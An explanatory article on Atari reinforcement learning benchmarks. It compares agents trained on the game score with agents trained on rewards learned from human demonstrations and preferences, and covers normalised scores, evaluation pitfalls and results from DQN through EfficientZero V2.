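# Known and learned rewards in Atari games: the gap in performance and what it implies for reward learning research

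## What separates a known reward from a learned one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions or estimates how much each is worth. In a video game, the score provides a known rule for calculating the reward. Most things people want done have no score, so someone must either write the rule by hand or have a program infer it from what people do and prefer. Researchers have trained agents with both known and inferred rules on the same set of Atari games.

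### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program play the console's games on an ordinary computer. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a test of general ability, in which researchers would try one agent design on many games without tailoring it to any of them. Atari games have since become the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, according to Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues in *OCAtari* (2023). In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues wrote that the games suit this purpose because they are varied enough to require general competence, they challenge human players, and outside developers wrote them, so researchers could not design them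 to favour a particular method.

Sixty times a second, the agent receives the image a human player would see, in colour and 210 by 160 pixels. It then chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the software's current documentation, lists them: eight directions and the centre position, each with or without the fire button. The environment returns a reward equal to the change in the game's score. A program can read the score directly from the console's 128 bytes of memory, so it doesn't have to decipher the digits on the screen.

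Researchers usually simplify this stream by shrinking each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels, stacking the last four images together, and repeating each chosen action for four frames, which leaves the agent about 15 decisions a second. The stacked images show which way a ball is moving, which a single image can't. The console has no source of randomness, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent could reach a high score by memorising one good sequence. Machado and colleagues therefore added "sticky actions". In the current version, the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with its previous one a quarter of the time.

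### Reward, policy, return and episode in Breakout

Breakout, released in 1978, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. Under Atari's rules, blue and aqua bricks are worth 1 point each, green and yellow bricks 4, and orange and red bricks 7. The player has five balls. Clearing the wall brings up a second one, and clearing both gives the maximum score of 864.

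A *reward function* is a rule that gives the agent a number at each step. The *true reward* in Atari experiments is the one a program computes from the game's score. In Breakout, it is 7 when the ball breaks a red brick, 1 when it breaks a blue one, and 0 at nearly all other steps. Losing a ball brings the game closer to its end but doesn't lower the score.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it sees. Formally, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each situation s. "Move the paddle towards the ball" is a crude policy for Breakout. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* lists four useful actions (do nothing, fire, right, left) and notes that the ball appears only when the player presses fire, so a policy of always doing nothing scores zero.

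An *episode* is one full game, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode. In Breakout, an episode ends when the player loses the fifth ball, and the return is the final score.

Most agents train to maximise a discounted version of this total, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number slightly below 1. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in *Rainbow* (2017), so a brick 100 decisions away, or just under seven seconds, counts for about 37% of its value. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum, even though researchers evaluate them on the undiscounted total.

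Clipping is a second way the reward can differ from the score. Point values vary enormously from game to game, so Rainbow and many other agents clip each reward to lie between −1 and 1. In Breakout, a red brick scores more points than a blue one, but after clipping both give the same reward. An agent "given the score" therefore often trains on a coarse version of it. The reward still counts as known, because a program computes it from the score and nobody has to guess the game's goal.

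### One task with the score, one without

When the reward is known, the agent receives the true reward at every step and must learn to play well. This is already hard, because the reward indicates how well things went but not which action would have been best. In Breakout, the agent scores when the ball hits the wall, some time after the paddle hit the ball, and it has to work out which of its many actions led to the points. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the agent must complete a long series of actions before it scores any points.

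In the second task, the screen and the joystick stay the same but the score disappears. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, covered the on-screen score with a black patch because a network could otherwise learn the goal by reading the digits. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also blacked out the score. Both teams withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, which would have revealed part of the goal.

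The agent must now find out what to aim for as well as how to achieve it, and people have to supply the first of these. Much of the work starts from *demonstrations*, recorded games with or without the player's button presses. Researchers call the player who supplied them the *expert*, who may be a person or another trained agent. Four sources of information recur:

- **Recorded games to copy.** *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, without any reward function.
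- **Recorded games from which to infer a reward.** *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, and then trains an agent on it.
- **Rankings of recorded games.** T-REX, the method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, none of which need be good.
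- **Comparisons of clips.** Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers.

All but the first produce a *learned reward*, which is a reward function (usually a neural network) that a program has fitted to evidence about what people want. Training then proceeds much as it would on the score, with the function's output in place of the points, though the learned reward may keep changing as new evidence comes in.

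Atari agents play for too long for a person to reward them directly. Those of Christiano and colleagues trained for 50 million decisions, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 decisions a second, while people spent at most about five hours giving judgements for each game. The learned reward uses those judgements to score everything else the agent does.

Human judgements need not match the game's score exactly. For Breakout, the written instructions asked judges to favour hitting the ball with the paddle and breaking the coloured bricks, and to mark down letting the ball fall off the bottom, although the score deducts nothing for a lost ball. The instructions did not mention that red bricks are worth seven times as much as blue ones.

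### Why researchers hide a score that exists

Breakout already has a score, so an agent doesn't need a learned reward to play it. Reward learning methods are meant for tasks without a score, such as Christiano and colleagues' examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express either goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on an approximate formula will often satisfy the formula without doing what the person who wrote it wanted.

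Tasks without a known reward offer no objective way to tell how well a method has worked. When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, they could only publish videos and let people judge. Atari games allow a stricter test, because researchers can train the agent without the score and then use the score to evaluate it. Ibarz and colleagues give this objective evaluation as one reason for using Atari. Another is faster experiments, because a program that has access to the score can replace the human judge. This program, called a *synthetic oracle*, instantly picks the clip with the higher true reward in each comparison, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times.

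Christiano and colleagues also state what success would mean. A reward function r *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever the sum of r over the first clip is larger. An agent that learns from those preferences ought then to collect a high total of r, ideally almost as high as if it had trained on r directly. This gives the gap between known and learned rewards a definite meaning. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π, counted in true reward. The gap on a given game is

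J(policy trained on the true reward) − J(policy trained on information from people).

Both terms use the true reward, although only the first agent had access to it. The same subtraction works for an agent that copies demonstrations and has no reward function. The result can be negative. Christiano and colleagues aimed only to do nearly as well as training on the score, but they pointed out that human feedback could do better if it guided the agent more helpfully along the way than the score did.

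One weakness of the test is that the score is itself a stand-in for what players care about. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. An agent that had correctly learned the main goal from people would score lower. Another weakness is that an agent can make progress in some games without having learned their purpose. In Breakout, an agent that merely keeps the ball in play will break bricks whether or not it has learned that bricks matter. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset for the BASALT competition in the building game Minecraft, makes the related objection that human feedback is not critical for identifying the task in most comparable benchmarks. The BASALT tasks are deliberately hard to specify through a reward, so they lack the hidden score that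 makes Atari results so easy to compare.

### The claim of 2018

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) wrote in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* that deep reinforcement learning algorithms at the time outperformed humans on 70% of Atari games, while no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had reached human-level performance on them. This suggested to them that the field had "more powerful tools for optimizing known objectives than for learning the objectives themselves". They wanted to learn objectives because, they argued, designing a reward function is difficult even for experienced engineers and impossible for end users, whereas showing the desired behaviour is often easier.

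The 70% figure holds up reasonably well. Tucker and colleagues took it from the Rainbow experiments. Hessel and colleagues report that Rainbow's median score across 57 games was 223% of a human expert's, and they graph the games above human level but give no count. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) puts the count at 40 of the 53 games it covers. Even if Rainbow fell short on all four remaining games, it would still be above human level on 40 of 57, or 70%. The figure does depend on which humans are the baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compares the same agent with human world records and finds it ahead on only one or two games.

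The other half of the claim, "no algorithm has", covers only inverse reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from demonstrations. It leaves out learning from comparisons of clips, which Christiano and colleagues had already used to match or beat training on the score in some games. The claim also partly reflects that hardly anyone had tried by 2018. Tucker and colleagues knew of only one earlier effort to apply inverse reinforcement learning to video games, and their own agent scored some points in Enduro but stayed far below the trained agent that served as its expert.

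The claim also described the field at the time it was made. In the same year, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons and reported superhuman play on two of nine games without using the game's reward. In 2019, T-REX produced agents that outscored the demonstrations they had learned from. This does not establish human-level play, since a demonstrator can be a poor player.

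## How are Atari results compared with human and expert play?

Scores can't be compared directly across games. A score of 20 is almost perfect in Pong, where the maximum is 21, but poor in Breakout. To combine results from several games, researchers rescale each score relative to two reference players, one bad and one good. The same agent can be rated "far above human" or "below human" depending on which good player they choose.

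### The human-normalised score

The usual scale is the *human-normalised score*:

(agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

An agent's normalized score is its game score minus the random score, divided by the human score minus the random score. Each game score is an average over several episodes, and the random score comes from a program that presses buttons at random. Random play therefore gets 0 and the reference human gets 1, or 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives this formula for the deep Q-network (DQN), the DeepMind agent that matched a professional games tester across 49 games in 2015. Subtracting the random score matters because some games award points for almost any play. In Crazy Climber, random play earns about 10,800 points, and the tester earned about 35,800.

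*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores for Breakout as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human tester. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) give a score of 612.5 for a strong agent from the Rainbow experiments. The agent's human-normalised score is (612.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 610.8 / 28.8 ≈ 21.2, or about 2,120%.

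The formula becomes unstable when the human scored little more than random play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde) reports Video Pinball scores of 17,668 for the human tester and 15,721 for random play, so every 1,947 extra points add 100% to the normalised score. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) reports a random-play score of 30,368 in the same game, which is higher than the tester's score. With that figure, the denominator is negative and a better agent gets a lower normalised score.

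### Mean, median and number of games above human

A summary figure for many games depends on how their scores are combined. Measured against the standard reference scores, the agent that scored 612.5 in Breakout reaches 8% in Montezuma's Revenge, 70% in Centipede, 93% in Venture, 184% in Hero and 2,121% in Breakout. Its mean over these five games is 495%, about five times human level. Its median is 93%, just below human level, and it beats the human in two of the five games.

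The gap between mean and median is unusually large in these five games, but it also appears in the full set, where Rainbow's mean is about 800% and its median is 223%. A few games with very high ratios pull up the mean. They have little effect on the median, but neither does how badly the agent does in its worst games. Its score in Montezuma's Revenge could be 0% or 60% instead of 8%, and the median for the five games would still be 93%. Counting the games above human level leaves out how far above or below that level the agent is in each game. Some researchers cap each game's contribution before averaging, as *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) does with scores measured against world records.

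The choice of games can also change how algorithms rank. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found this when comparing DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, and he advises researchers to analyse games individually. That advice suits reward learning particularly well, since its experiments often cover fewer than ten games, and a median over nine games, for example, is the result in just one of them.

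### Who is the reference human?

A score of 100% usually means matching the average score of one person, DeepMind's tester. According to *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), the tester practised each game for two hours, and DeepMind then averaged the scores of 20 further episodes. Tsividis and colleagues also recruited people online to play a game they had never played before for at least 15 minutes. In three of the four games, these newcomers reached the tester's level within that time. The comparison somewhat favours the newcomers, because it uses each newcomer's best score so far but the tester's average. Still, a score of 100% is closer to competent play than to a champion's.

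Papers also use two different sets of human scores. For Enduro, Zhang and colleagues list 309.6 from DeepMind's 2015 paper and 860.5 from a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues. For Seaquest, they list 20,182 and 42,055. Later work such as *Atari-5* (2022) uses 860.5 for Enduro, and some papers credit the higher figures to the 2015 paper. A player who scores 641 in Enduro has 207% of the human score by the 2015 figure and 74% by the 2016 figure.

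Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using world records as the 100% mark instead. They found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that verifies them. The median record is about 4,400% on the tester's scale. Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1% on the record scale.

Toromanoff and colleagues' proposal, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning), also fixes the conditions of play, including episode length. Record holders played for hours, but researchers commonly stop an agent after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. SABER lets an episode run for up to 100 hours and stops it after five minutes without reward. When they retrained Rainbow, it beat no records within 5 minutes, one within 30 minutes, and three under the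 SABER limit.

World records are also an imperfect comparison, because a record is one person's best game while an agent's score is an average. The figures also depend on which version of a game the record keeper accepts. For Montezuma's Revenge, for example, Toromanoff and colleagues list 1,219,200 and Zhang and colleagues list 400,000, both from Twin Galaxies.

Playing conditions can affect scores as much as skill does. Zhang and colleagues recorded amateurs on a system that paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. People take about a quarter of a second to react, which at normal speed is long enough to miss the ball in Breakout. With the pauses, the amateurs averaged 439.7 points in 15-minute sessions, more than 14 times the tester's score. The table below applies the formula to the same agent's Breakout score of 612.5, changing only the reference player.

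| Reference player in Breakout | Reference score | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's professional tester | 30.5 | 2,121% |
| Demonstrator used by Ibarz and colleagues | 38 | 1,683% |
| Amateurs with the game paused at each frame | 439.7 | 139% |
| World record | 864 | 71% |

### The expert as the reference

Studies of learning from demonstrations often need a different comparison, namely whether the agent plays as well as the expert it learned from. The formula keeps its shape:

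(agent's score − random score) / (expert's score − random score)

A result above 100% means the agent beat its expert, however good or bad the expert was. Ibarz and colleagues took their demonstrations from a game tester whose skill varied widely between games. The last column of this table gives the tester's score on the standard human-normalised scale.

| Game | Episodes | Average score | Lowest to highest | Human-normalised average |
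|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4 | 16,204 | 12,594 to 19,844 | 96% |
| Breakout | 9 | 38 | 17 to 79 | 126% |
| Enduro | 5 | 641 | 383 to 803 | 74% |
| Hero | 5 | 71,023 | 35,155 to 99,320 | 235% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 33,220 | 32,300 to 34,900 | 699% |
| Pong | 3 | −8 | −12 to 0 | 36% |
| Private Eye | 5 | 72,415 | 70,375 to 74,456 | 104% |
| Q*bert | 5 | 89,210 | 80,700 to 99,450 | 670% |
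| Seaquest | 7 | 74,374 | 56,510 to 101,120 | 177% |

The demonstrator averaged −8 in Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and so was losing to the computer. Ibarz and colleagues called their agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro, the two games in which the demonstrator was weakest on the standard scale. The claim holds up in Pong, where the agent's 19 points are 313% of the demonstrator's level and 112% of the level of DeepMind's tester. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrator scored seven times as much as the tester, and the agent's 3,000 points are 63% of the tester's level but only 9% of the demonstrator's.

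The expert can also be a trained agent. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) normalises some of its results by the scores of Double DQN, an improved DQN, instead of human scores. If the expert is an agent trained on the true reward, subtracting the normalised score from 100% directly gives the gap between known and learned rewards, as a share of what training on the true reward gains over random play.

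Comparison with a trained expert reveals little about human ability, though, and it can be useless in games that are hard for agents. Kurin and colleagues list a score of 0 in Montezuma's Revenge for both DQN and random play, so the formula would divide by zero if DQN were the expert.

### Recordings of human play

Ibarz and colleagues had three to nine episodes per game, played by one skilled person. Two public datasets contain much more play, of very different quality.

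Kurin and colleagues collected the Atari Grand Challenge dataset through a website where anyone could play. The first release has 2,367 episodes, about 45 hours of play, from Space Invaders, Q*bert, Ms. Pac-Man, Video Pinball and Montezuma's Revenge. A later copy has about 4,300 episodes and 17 million frames, based on adding up the counts in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020). The dataset doesn't include Breakout or Pong because players control those games with a paddle, and the researchers could not replay its noisy signal exactly.

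The players ranged from beginners to experts. Their Q*bert scores ran from 25 to 41,425, and the highest was about half of 80,700, the lowest score by Ibarz and colleagues' expert demonstrator. In Video Pinball, the volunteers' best score, 67,150, was roughly twice the best in Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations. This range lets researchers test how demonstration quality affects an agent, but it also means that "trained on human play" can describe training on anything from a novice's first attempt to expert play.

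Atari-HEAD, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues recorded with paused games, contains 117 hours of play and nearly 8 million actions by four amateurs across 20 games, including Breakout. It also records where the players looked on the screen. Pausing helps players score higher, and it makes their play easier for a program to imitate because each button press is paired with the image that prompted it. At normal speed, players press a button about a quarter of a second after that image appears, so a program that pairs each press with the current image learns from mismatched examples.

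In eight games, the amateurs' scores in longer sessions were comparable to or better than the world records. But an agent that matches these players has matched people who had unlimited time to think. The 15-minute sessions, by contrast, lower the human scores in games where points build up with time. In Enduro, the amateurs averaged 336, below the tester's score of 860.5 that most papers use, but one of them reached 4,886 in a two-hour session.

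### How the goal leaks to an agent that cannot see the score

Withholding the reward does not remove every clue to the goal. The most obvious clue is the score on the screen, which Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues covered. Ibarz and colleagues once covered it slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

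The end of an episode is a subtler clue. In ordinary training, an agent counts no reward after the episode ends. Suppose that a reward function has learned nothing and returns the same number c at every step. An agent that survives for T steps then collects a discounted return of

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

If c is positive, this total grows with T, and the best policy is to stay alive. If c is negative, the best policy is to end the game quickly. In Breakout, staying alive means returning the ball, which breaks bricks and scores points. An agent could therefore improve at Breakout with a reward function that contains no information about the game. If training also treats each lost life as the end of an episode, the agent receives the end-of-episode signal five times per game.

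This *survival bias* affects adversarial imitation, in which an agent trains to fool a classifier that tries to tell its play from the expert's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a piece of play came from the expert. This reward is positive for every D between 0 and 1. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that popular methods implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends, so the agent gains by surviving. This reward has worked well in environments that call for a survival bonus. A reward that is always negative, such as log D, cannot teach an agent to value survival, but it can suit tasks that should finish quickly.

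A researcher who chooses the form of reward to suit the game has supplied part of the goal by hand. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* proposes a correction that lets one form of reward work for both kinds of task.

Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from their agent, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted after the last life. When the synthetic oracle compares clips, it applies a penalty at the end of an episode, which the agent must learn as part of the reward. Pong has no such penalty, presumably because a game of Pong ends after a win as well as after a loss. Ibarz and colleagues used the same setup. The appendix by Christiano and colleagues is not entirely clear about how episodes were handled, since it also lists "life loss ending an episode" among the standard Atari settings.

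Hiding episode boundaries from the agent can lower its score. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues' agent never learned to resurface, because the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty for running out of air. It scored 500, while a comparable agent trained on the true reward scored 12,400. Some of that gap comes from hiding the episode boundaries, and some from the difficulty of learning from comparisons how much more a rescued diver is worth than a destroyed enemy.

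Skipping the remedy does more harm, because a good score then no longer shows that the agent learned the goal from people. Researchers can skip it without noticing. Castro reports that Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two widely used libraries, end an episode at each lost life by default, while Gymnasium and Dopamine do not. In his experiments, this setting had a large effect on DQN's scores even though DQN trains on the true reward. Where episode boundaries remain visible, researchers can check for a leak by training the same agent on a constant reward, or on curiosity alone, and measuring its score.

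A synthetic oracle also gives the agent indirect access to the score, though only for a small part of its training. Ibarz and colleagues calculate that their 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%. People sometimes misread the clips or pursue a different goal, but the oracle does neither, so results with an oracle show how well an agent can learn from nearly ideal answers.

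### Tuning, repeated runs and sticky actions

Researchers who hide the score from the agent can still use it to make their own choices. Kurin and colleagues tested their imitation agent on 100 games after every 100,000 training updates, kept the version with the highest average score, and then retested it. Christiano and colleagues took most of their training settings from earlier reinforcement learning work in which the true reward was available. Researchers could not make these choices in the same way for a task without a score, so Atari results probably overstate how well the methods would do on such tasks. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and testing on another, and notes that this has become less common.

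Unequal tuning can also create a gap or hide one. Castro recalls that SimPLe, an agent designed to learn from about two hours of play, appeared to beat Rainbow until other researchers tuned Rainbow for the same short training and found that it performed much better. An agent trained on a learned reward could lose to one trained on the score because researchers have spent years tuning settings for agents that train on the score.

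Two runs of the same method can also differ by chance, so researchers start each run from a different *seed*, a number that determines its random choices, and average the results. Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs with the oracle but ran only one per game with human judges. Ibarz and colleagues ran each setup with the oracle three times. Their Breakout scores varied greatly, depending on whether the agent learned to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind the wall. A difference between two methods in that game may therefore be due to chance.

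Studies use few training runs because each one takes so much computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week to train one agent on one game, and about a year of processor time for the whole set of games. They ran the full benchmark once per method and used five seeds on only 14 games.

Randomness within the game matters too, especially for agents that learn from recordings. Kurin and colleagues saved the starting state and the button presses while people played, rather than images, and the console software later reproduced every game exactly. Sticky actions stop an agent from reproducing a good player's game by repeating the same button presses. Both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues describe only a weaker safeguard, a random number of idle moves at the start of each game.

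Such settings can shift scores nearly as much as a better algorithm does. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with the rules that Machado and colleagues recommended (sticky actions, no information about lost lives, and all 18 joystick actions), its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the world-record level. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is close to the 1.8-point difference between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. Subtracting one paper's learned-reward score from another paper's true-reward score can therefore measure a difference in rules, so a reliable estimate of the gap requires both agents to play under the same conditions.

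## How well do agents play Atari when they are given the score?

Agents trained on the true reward set the level that agents with a learned reward have to match, and that level has risen a great deal since 2015. With enough play, one agent design can beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard set. After about two hours of play per game, the best agents beat it in roughly half of a 26-game set. Most of these agents build on deep Q-learning.

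### Deep Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values exactly could play optimally by always picking the action with the highest value.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give the condition that the best achievable values satisfy, known as the Bellman optimality equation:

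Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and E is the average over any randomness in the game. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly adjusts its estimate of the left side towards the right side.

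A table with one entry per game situation would be far too large. Ms. Pac-Man alone has up to 10⁷⁷ states, according to Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man*. The deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network that takes in the last four images and outputs a value for each action. Similar images get similar values, so the agent can handle situations it has never met. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this end-to-end learning, because the network goes from raw pixels to joystick actions without hand-designed features.

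Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability it takes a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a *replay buffer*, a large memory of past play.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer. Consecutive images are nearly identical, and a mixed batch keeps the network from fitting only the last few seconds of play.
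4. It calculates a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), for each item in the batch. The values of the next actions come from the *target network*, a frozen copy of the main network that the program refreshes only now and then. Without it, every update would also shift the targets.
5. It adjusts the main network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets.

Suppose that the ball in Breakout is about to hit a red brick and the network values "right" at 2.0. The agent moves right, the brick breaks and the score rises by 7, which clipping reduces to a reward of 1. For the next image, the target network gives 1.6 for doing nothing, 1.5 for fire, 2.2 for right and 1.9 for left. With γ = 0.99,

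target = 1 + 0.99 × 2.2 = 3.178,

error = 3.178 − 2.0 = 1.178.

If the update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.178 ≈ 2.12. If the game had ended at this step, the target would be the reward alone, because there would be no next situation.

The earlier decision to hit the ball also gets credit for the brick, because each target includes the estimated value of the next situation. Once the estimated value just before the brick breaks has risen, the target for the preceding decision rises too, and this repeats back to the decision to hit the ball.

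Clipping lets researchers use the same learning settings in every game, as Castro notes, but it hides differences in how many points rewards are worth. Some newer agents instead compress large values with a function that grows roughly like a square root, which keeps large rewards distinguishable from small ones.

Taking the maximum over noisy estimates also biases the target upward. If all four next actions in the example are really worth 1.8 and their estimates differ only because of noise, the maximum is still 2.2, which makes the target about 0.4 too high. Double DQN reduces this bias by using the main network to select the next action and the target network to estimate its value, so the same error is less likely to affect both steps.

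*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes another source of overestimation. After a rewarded action, the network tends to raise its value estimate for the same action in the next, similar-looking image. The maximum then selects that action, which raises the first estimate again. If the agent kept replaying one such step, the estimate would climb towards r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a clipped reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. Even when the reward is exact, much of the work in deep Q-learning goes into controlling errors that come from the agent's own value estimates.

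### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent plays for a short stretch, and a second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. The *advantage* A is the return that followed an action minus the critic's estimate. If the estimate was 2.0 and the return was 3.2, A is 1.2. Training moves the policy's weights in the direction A∇log π(a|s), which makes an action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A2C (advantage actor-critic) does this on several copies of the game at once and discards the experience after one update. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) reuses each batch for several updates, but it removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value, because one large step can ruin a good policy.

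In reward learning experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A2C, and T-REX uses PPO. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) reports that PPO consistently performs worse than the best agents that learn from stored experience. A fair estimate of the gap between learned and known rewards therefore compares PPO trained on a learned reward with PPO trained on the true reward, not with the record scores below.

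### From DQN to all 57 games

Rainbow added six improvements to the 2015 DQN, including Double DQN and more frequent replay of surprising experience, and reached a median score of 223% of the human reference. The standard training length for both is 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play.

Two later agents scored much higher. MuZero (2019) learns a model that predicts the rewards and values that would follow from a sequence of actions, and it searches through imagined sequences before each move. R2D2 (2018) has a memory of earlier images and learns from many copies of the game at once. MuZero passed the human reference in 51 games and R2D2 in 52, but they often learned almost nothing in the rest. MuZero reached 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

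*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human reference in all 57 games. The table gives the paper's human-normalised results, including those for Never Give Up (NGU), the exploration agent that Agent57 builds on.

| Agent | Games above human | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGU | 51 | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64% |
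| R2D2 | 52 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 50% |
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 2,382% | 0.03% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 117% |

MuZero has the highest mean and median scores, but Agent57 does far better in its weakest games than MuZero does in its own. The Agent57 figures are somewhat inflated because Badia and colleagues report the highest average score the agent reached at any point in training.

Agent57 also needed a lot of play. It passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass it in Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a successor, MEME, that cut this experience 200-fold. In Alien, MEME averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 had about 3,100 after a billion.

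The agent from *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) has the highest mean, which *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports as 11,236%, compared with about 123,000% for human world records. A few games account for most of the agent's mean, and it gets about 22% of the human reference in Private Eye and about 3% in Pitfall. No later agent is known to have improved on both this mean and Agent57's result across all 57 games.

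Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on reducing the computation needed for training and on the hardest games. Clark and colleagues gave Beyond The Rainbow, a strong DQN descendant, a memory covering 160 past observations. Their method, RISE, stores fixed summaries of these observations so that the agent doesn't have to process the images again at every update. RISE raised the agent's typical score across the Atari benchmark by 35.6%. A full run of 200 million frames takes less than a day on one high-end desktop computer.

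### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark covers 26 games and allows an agent 100,000 decisions in each, or just under two hours of play. The human tester practiced each game for the same time, but already knew what balls, ladders and enemies were. The benchmark leaves out most games that demand long exploration, which helps the agents.

MuZero is strong with a large budget but gets a median of only 23% here. EfficientZero (2021) adapted it to learn more from each frame and reached 109%, the first median above the human reference. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) instead uses Q-learning without a model of the game. It performs up to eight updates per decision, whereas DQN performs one update every four decisions. To keep a large network from overfitting so little data, BBF periodically resets some of the network's layers and also trains the network to predict its own internal description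 of future images.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2019) | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 195% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% |
| TWISTER (2025) | 162% | 77% |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 157% | 71% |
| Stabilised Q-learning ensemble (2026) | 180% | 105% |

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) still has the best published mean and median, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) calls it the state of the art. EfficientZero V2 beats the human reference in 15 of the 26 games, according to its own table. In Breakout, it scores 400 after two hours of play, compared with the human tester's 30.5. TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), set a record only among agents that learn a model of the game but don't search ahead with it.

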